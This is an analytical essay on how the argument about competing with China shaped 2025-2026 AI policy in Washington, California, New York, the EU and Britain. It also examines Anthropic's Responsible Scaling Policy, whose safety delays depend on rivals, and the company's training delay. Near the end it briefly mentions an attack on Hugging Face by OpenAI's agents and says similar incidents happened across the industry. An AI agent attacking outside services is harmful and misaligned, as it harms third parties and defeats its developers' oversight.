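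The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) gives the official reason, that Biden's requirements "would stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". Neither document names China or any other rival, or estimates how long the reports took to prepare. The fact sheet asserts premise 4, that safety rules slow a country enough to lose its lead, without supporting it. Biden's order covered many other subjects, and some of its requirements may have been burdensome, but it is hard to see how having to send in test results would cause a serious delay.

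Some testing continued after the reporting duty ended. NIST, the federal standards agency, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Without the duty, the government depended on each company's willingness to share its findings.

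### The moratorium that the Senate rejected

Next, in May 2025, House Republicans targeted state AI laws by adding a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill that barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reports that the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. At the time the states had about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending, including laws on hiring and housing.

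Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that supporters of the provision said a patchwork of state laws would both stifle innovation and hinder competition with China. Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee combined the two reasons in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, which says that the provision "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race" by encouraging investment and sparing developers from inconsistent laws. Most of the trade groups quoted there make the same case. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues instead that a pause would allow time to get regulation right, a reason that does not depend on competition with China.

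Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money to fit it into a budget bill. His committee described a $500 million AI programme that states could choose to join if they accepted the terms. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the language held $42 billion in broadband grants hostage. Her account, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, and groups ranging from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left.

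Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a weaker version with Cruz, abandoned it, and then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate removed it on July 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear that the moratorium would fail.

Axios (2025) reports that the Republican opponents thought their states had valuable AI laws and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. A senator could hold both objections and still accept everything Cruz said about China. Cantwell also appealed to American leadership, saying that the vote made room for a federal framework that would advance it while protecting consumers. If the moratorium was, as Abiri says, the "apotheosis" of the thinking he criticises, that thinking was weaker in Congress than its prominence in speeches suggested.

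The vote had a large practical effect because the House's version of the moratorium would have blocked California and New York from enforcing the laws they each passed later that year on the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

### The AI Action Plan

Three weeks after the vote, on July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025) quotes Trump's preamble, which calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The first policy section likewise says that to maintain global leadership, American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape." The plan's full text is in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

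The plan directed agencies to identify and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, and to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding. But it also recognised states' right to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, which made it milder than the moratorium.

The White House also wanted to limit enforcement after harm occurs. It called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had begun under Biden. It wanted the commission to drop any theory of liability that unduly burdened AI innovation, and to seek changes to past orders that did so. The administration used the same competitive reasoning to weaken both advance rules and the later enforcement that supporters of light-touch regulation say can take their place.

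On other safety matters the plan kept or strengthened Biden's policies. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with developers to test how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making biological or chemical weapons. Biden had told agencies to make the researchers they funded buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, and had suggested that an attestation would be enough to show compliance. Trump's plan asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also called for tighter export controls on chips, and for more research into how models work internally because the armed forces cannot safely rely on unpredictable systems.

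The plan also gives America's lead as a reason for testing. Since American models are the most capable, their dangers are likely to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". The leading country finds the dangers first and has time to prepare for a rival that will soon have the same abilities. This is a good argument for measuring those abilities, though the plan let companies decide whether to take part.

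### The December 2025 order against state laws

After failing in Congress, the administration tried to restrain the states by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on December 11, states the race argument plainly. It says the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

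The order also objects to state laws on three grounds: they form a patchwork that is hard for start-ups to comply with; some, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, may force models to give false answers; and some regulate business outside the state's borders. Only the first objection has much to do with speed, and none of the three depends on the United States having rivals.

A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funding. The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to some of their remaining broadband funding, and other agencies would consider withholding grants from states that passed or enforced such laws. Five months earlier,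 the risk to broadband funding had helped defeat the moratorium.

The order doesn't name any law on frontier models, but it could affect those in California and New York, which consist mostly of disclosure duties. It required the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, but he didn't list catastrophic risk among the exemptions.

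By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). States were still passing AI laws, including ones on frontier models in New York and California.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In spring 2026 the administration itself began to want more oversight of AI. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos with exceptional hacking abilities, which CIO Dive says "upended the White House's calculus on AI". Officials spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that the system would have been voluntary and that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

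Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. Hours before the ceremony he called it off, saying that the United States was leading China and everybody else and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026)). David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had led a last-minute push against the order. Trump also called the lead "very substantial" and said the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026)).

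A voluntary review is an odd target for the race argument. A company that feared losing ground could have refused to take part, and two of the companies most likely to be delayed had no objection. A very substantial lead would also leave more room for delay than a narrow one. Opponents may have worried that companies would find it hard to refuse the national security agencies, making the programme voluntary only in name. What happened to Anthropic three weeks later gives that worry some support.

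Trump signed a slimmer version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It credits America's lead partly to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It also rules out using the section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The table compares the signed version with the cancelled draft and the reporting duty that Trump had repealed.

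| | Biden's order, 2023 | Cancelled draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What the government gets | Reports and test results | Access to models for testing | Access to models for testing |
| Time for review | No waiting period | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" |

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, says that opponents of regulation used the China argument to block the first draft of the order and would use it against any attempt to strengthen the second. He replies that China's rules demand far more than either version. CIO Dive reports that technology executives and some of Trump's advisers had called 90 days too long. PBS reports that 30 days was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

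The June order goes further than Biden's reporting duty in one respect, because government testers can examine a model themselves instead of reading about a company's own tests. But it covers a narrower range of dangers. The government identifies "covered frontier models" by measuring their cyber abilities, whereas Biden's duty also covered biological weapons and self-replication. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a shift from AI safety to AI security. It also warns that the voluntary review will miss dangers if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review period is too short.

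### The export restriction on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, his administration told Anthropic in a letter to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models down for all its customers to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

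The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description, which said the letter cited "national security authorities". Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and that they turned to export law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology rules, records that the Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30.

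For those 18 days, security concerns outweighed the race argument. The White House first let Mythos return on a limited basis, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios). After the White House also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, Sacks objected that the country was straying from its strategy for winning.

Critics in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* said the restriction amounted to a licensing system. In some ways it was harsher. A licensing law would normally tell companies in advance which tests their models must pass and how to appeal a refusal. Anthropic's customers also lost models they were already using, which the research firm Gartner said no government had forced before.

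The restriction also had competitive drawbacks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the loss of Mythos and Fable as an example of what can happen to countries that rely too heavily on certain models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that some users would now see open Chinese models as an attractive back-up. That is a setback if, as OpenAI argued in 2025, the race is partly about whose models the world builds on. Leicht added that no other country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

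Asked about the restriction, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that the administration was balancing innovation with national security, and that Trump remained committed to America's technological dominance. The White House thus kept the race argument even while acting against it. It treated the lead as one interest among several and decided that national security mattered more in the case of a specific danger in two models. People who want binding safety rules ask for the same kind of weighing, but before release and with published criteria.

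### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called on his fellow frontier developers to slow down together, and Altman and Musk agreed. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Trump's answer to reporters in Ireland on September 13. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising the subject and "bringing up things that won't happen".

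That reply combines the argument that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down with the claim that the dangers are imaginary. Trump repeated the second claim the next day, when he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. If the dangers were imaginary, there would be no reason to slow down even if China had no AI. The race argument matters only if the danger is real and someone has to decide whether avoiding it is worth losing ground to China.

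House Speaker Mike Johnson, who cited competition to CNN the same Sunday, also proposed summoning the executives to the White House to "close the door and sort this out", according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a repost of a Fox News report. Later that month the administration and six companies agreed on the voluntary accord on superintelligence. The refusal in September left existing duties in place, but it meant that the new commitments were promises and not law.

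Trump's language softened after that, but his position on binding rules did not. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Taken literally, this accepts some loss of speed, so the disagreement is about how much. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reports that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He has not said where he draws the line between guardrails and robust regulation.

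### Preemption in Congress

The campaign for a federal law that would override the states continued after the Senate's vote in 2025, and Cruz kept arguing for a national approach. In the Senate Commerce Committee release on his policy framework, he says that "AI is coming whether you like it or not" and that the question is therefore which nation wins the race. Congress would still have to decide, in any law that replaces the states' rules, whether AI companies must test their models.

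The US proposals of 2026 include some requirements for AI systems. In early June, a bipartisan group released a discussion draft that, according to Pillsbury, would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempt certain state laws. The Congressional Research Service lists a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would set transparency and assessment requirements and provide for security testing of frontier models. It also lists a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require certain systems to be evaluated before deployment.

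A temporary override paired with federal testing is very different from the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws for ten years without replacing them. The override would also address the companies' complaint about fifty sets of rules.

By mid-September 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and Garekar found neither firm plans nor the will to regulate. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Trump can still veto what it passes, so any law that overrides state AI laws will probably have to be acceptable to both him and the Democrats.

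### California and New York

State governments have faced a version of the argument in which the rival is often another state that might attract the industry. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI opposed the bill in a public letter, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that federal rules would protect America's lead better than state ones.

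Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based in California, and he warned against holding back innovation. But his main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". That objection supports a better-targeted law, and possibly a broader one. Newsom did not mention China, and he agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

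Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Large frontier developers must now publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's yearly audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Newsom presented the law as proof that a state could protect the public while its AI industry kept thriving.

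In New York the China argument was more explicit. Leading the Future, a political campaign group funded by AI investors and executives, attacked the state's RAISE Act in November 2025 as the kind of law that would help China win. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, days after Trump's order against state laws. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The legislature's version would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The agreed version relies on disclosure and incident reports, with a maximum fine of $3 million.

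Opponents of regulation failed to stop California or New York from legislating, but both laws lost the duties most likely to delay a release. Fear of losing the industry probably contributed, as did ordinary lobbying, doubts about whether auditors knew how to judge a frontier model, and the wish for New York's law to match California's.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union has the most extensive AI law among the democracies, and its leaders worry more about never gaining a lead in AI than about losing one. Abiri cites the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, in which the European Commission aimed to make the EU a global leader in AI and called for more competitiveness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide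 who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to postpone them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Competitiveness was the theme of the whole package, but the Commission also had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Companies could not plan without them, and this would justify some delay even if Europe had no competitors.

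The proposal left the main duties on frontier developers unchanged. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The competitive argument therefore mainly delayed European rules on how businesses and public authorities use AI, whereas in Washington it was first used against the reporting duty on frontier models.

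The European Union also shows how one government's actions can strengthen the race argument elsewhere. In early June 2026 it launched an initiative to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, including American AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single supplier or country. A few days later, the US government suddenly restricted Anthropic's models, which gave European governments another reason to want their own frontier models.

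In Britain the argument helped to delay a promised law on AI. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July. By January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer was promising to move fast to "win the global race" and to test and understand AI before regulating it. The next month Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the British press reported that ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced the bill.

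Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, still tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The companies can release a model whatever the institute finds, because ministers have postponed the law that might have given its findings legal force.

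## The case for safety-minded developers staying at the frontier

Some of the people most worried about AI are developers who argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among the first to build it, because they will take precautions that others might skip and can get the rest of the industry to adopt them. Dario Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on this reasoning. The company has since written part of it into its safety policy, which now makes its promises to delay a dangerous model depend on what its rivals are doing.

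### Why Amodei thinks nobody can stop AI

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, compares powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that outthinks Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thinks it could arrive within a year or two, and that a competent security official might call it the most serious threat in a century. Even so, he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He gives his reasons in this order:

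1. The recipe is simple. Powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power, so it was probably inevitable once humans had invented the transistor.
2. If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because AI has enormous economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal.

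The point about the transistor supports only the weak reading of the race argument, that somebody will eventually build the technology. Engineers invented the transistor in 1947, so a technology can be inevitable in this sense and still be eighty years away.

The claim that other companies would be nearly as fast matters more to a single developer, and Amodei later gave rough estimates of the gaps. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he thinks only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. With gaps that small, one company's withdrawal might delay a given ability by only a few months, or somewhat longer if its competitors had been relying on its work.

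Amodei says authoritarian countries are willing to keep developing AI, but he thinks democracies can slow them down. His essay proposes denying them chips and chip-making equipment, which would hold them back for a few years and give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. For example, if the controls put China two years behind and a one-year lead is comfortable enough, American developers can use the other year to work on safety. Amodei would manage the race among companies within democracies with industry standards and regulation under a common legal framework.

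So he accepts most of the race argument but not its usual conclusion about regulation. He did write that the rules of early 2026 should impose the least burden necessary, and that stronger ones should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. But by September he thought the danger was serious enough to ask frontier developers to slow down together.

### What a careful developer adds

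The argument that people worried about AI should help to build it needs two claims, that nobody can stop AI and that a careful developer makes the whole industry safer by taking part. The first claim isn't enough by itself, because a worried person could instead work for a regulator or study other people's models.

In his November essay, Amodei defends this claim by arguing that developers can change the risk from AI through how they train and test their models, and by holding one back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Anthropic's founders therefore believed that the company's existence could lower the overall risk from AI.

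Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on its rivals a "race to the top". The company publishes safety methods that others can adopt. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Anthropic (2026) gives a larger example in announcing a new safety policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first, in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such company frameworks as a foundation for the later laws in California, New York and the European Union. The timing fits Amodei's account, but the British government was also asking AI companies to publish safety policies in autumn 2023, so Anthropic's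 example was probably not the only cause.

A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but, as Amodei acknowledges, it also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safeguards. He considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the improved safeguards justify the faster race. Since Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead.

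The two men disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, as Amodei believes, then spreading good practice is worth speeding up AI development somewhat. If they can't, Anthropic is helping its rivals reach a dangerous technology sooner with precautions that won't work.

Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic has grown. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some argued that it had pushed the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI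 models build more capable successors.

### From a promise to pause to promises about rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI summarises it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

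The promise already had an exception for competition. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic made competition central to its policy in version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026. It has revised the policy four times since, mostly to clarify definitions and strengthen outside review. The newest version listed on its policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, is 3.4, which took effect on July 8 (Anthropic, 2026).

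Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but each has reason not to do so alone. The total risk from AI depends on many developers. Anthropic argues that if one paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

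An invented example shows what this argument requires. Suppose each of four developers adds half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe if it takes care and two points if it doesn't. Small risks roughly add up, so the total is 2 percent if all four take care, 8 percent if none does, and 6.5 percent if only one does. In the last case, the careful developer can do little by itself to lower the total.

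If the careful developer now stops altogether, the total risk falls to 6 percent, unless the others become more dangerous without it. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the combined risk from the other three by more than half a percentage point. That could easily happen if they had been copying the careful developer's safeguards.

But the 2023 promise applied when a developer's safeguards were not good enough. Such a developer might be adding two points of risk instead of half a point, so its pause would do net harm only if it raised the risk from the other three by more than two points. The argument for staying at the frontier is therefore much stronger for a developer that is already safe than for one that needs to pause to become safe. A developer also loses less influence by pausing for a few months than by leaving the field.

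Anthropic gave further reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. It had found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments were putting competitiveness first.

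Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND considers the top level of its five-level scale for protecting a model's weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. The difficulty explains why a company might fail to meet a standard, but the case for continuing after failing depends on the argument about competitors.

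Since February the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a group backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it. This would probably require the second-highest security level on RAND's scale. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test alignment systematically and publish reports on risk. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

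### Three developers under Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains safety commitments that apply only if competitors behave in a stated way. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or imminently will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
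| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it meets or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which it could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

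For example, a developer with this policy might have just built a highly capable model but need another six months to protect it from theft by a foreign state.

If the work takes six months and the nearest rival is a year behind, the developer must wait, and it will still be six months ahead when it finishes. But the commitment lasts only while the developer considers its lead significant. If the work takes 15 months and the developer considers a three-month lead too small, the commitment expires after nine months, with the work unfinished.

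If the developer's rivals are a month behind but have all shown that they can contain the risk, it must again wait, this time until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, even if they overtake it. In practice, the developer may struggle to show that this scenario applies, because it needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, including any in China that publish little about their safeguards.

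Finally, suppose that one of the rivals a month behind is careless. The developer has no clear lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so neither commitment to delay applies. If a more careful rival has a better safeguard that the developer could feasibly adopt, the developer must try to match it, but can release its model in the meantime. Anthropic writes in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that it clarified in April, after comments from readers, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

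A single careless company can thus release all the careful ones from their commitments. If three developers adopted Appendix A and a fourth refused, none of the three would have to delay in a close race. If the fourth also adopted it and could prove that its safeguards worked, all four would have to keep up with one another. Anthropic hopes for the second outcome, and writes that such commitments may help to avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom" if other developers invest in showing that they take safety seriously.

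Anthropic still has some duties when it faces a careless rival. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and continues partly because its own systems add little to that risk, it must publish its reasoning. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must both approve. These rules make it harder to use competition as a casual excuse, but they don't prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

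### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors wrote similar conditions into their policies in 2025. That February, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to say that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that the measures would protect society only if all relevant developers took them.

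OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

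OpenAI therefore sets a fixed requirement and states when it may relax it, while Anthropic states when it must wait. The difference matters most when a rival is careless, a case in which OpenAI promised to remain safer than that rival. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, but makes no firm promise about the more advanced systems that Appendix A covers. At all three companies, executives decide whether a competitor's behaviour has triggered the clause.

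Anthropic introduced its exception in October 2024, before its two competitors introduced their clauses. There is no proof that either competitor copied it, but a race to the top could spread exceptions as easily as safeguards.

### The dispute over dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended version 3.0 in an interview with TIME. As quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system allowed flexible responses instead of binding the company in advance. Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

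Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original promise, advocated for the changes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 a matter of trust*, he thinks making specific commitments was a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. His view has some support, since Anthropic found that the thresholds it had set in advance were too vague to determine when it should act.

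Mowshowitz criticises both the new policy and the way Anthropic abandoned the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complains that a finished model no longer has to pass any test before release: "You can just release things." He reads Appendix A as committing Anthropic to safety only when it leads. That is slightly too harsh on version 3.4, which also requires a delay when all the competitors are careful. But he is right that the policy makes no such commitment in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation people fear most in an AI race.

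He also asks how much Anthropic benefited from people who acted on its promises. By Amodei's own account, many employees joined because of the company's responsible practices. Some of these employees may have relied on the promise to pause, and legislators who modelled their laws on company frameworks may have too.

The mast metaphor undermines the argument of the board member who used it. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind. Someone who expects commercial pressure to distort a company's judgement will want the company to bind itself in advance for the same reason. Karnofsky's side can answer that a badly chosen commitment may force a company to do something useless or harmful, and that a promise the company will break under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it. Both concerns are reasonable. They favour clear commitments with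 a fair process for changing them, but they don't settle whether competition is a good enough reason to change them.

### The threshold announcement and the delay

The dispute became less hypothetical in November 2026. Under Anthropic's policy, the company reaches its threshold for automated research if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for 81-fold growth.

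On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was going by its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations of future models, and not by anything its current models had done. The day before, Anthropic had judged in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

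The announcement may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agrees with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Appendix A covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, so it could apply before such a model exists, but Anthropic's own statements suggest that neither commitment to delay applies. A company rarely more than a few months ahead of its American rivals would struggle to produce clear evidence that none of them will soon catch up, or to show that every competitor has the risk under control. In September Amodei treated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning to all frontier companies, and wrote that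 similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The company's position in November therefore looked most like the close race for which its policy contains no commitment to delay.

On November 30 Amodei announced that, despite the competition, Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are so close together. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over China. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.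 Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

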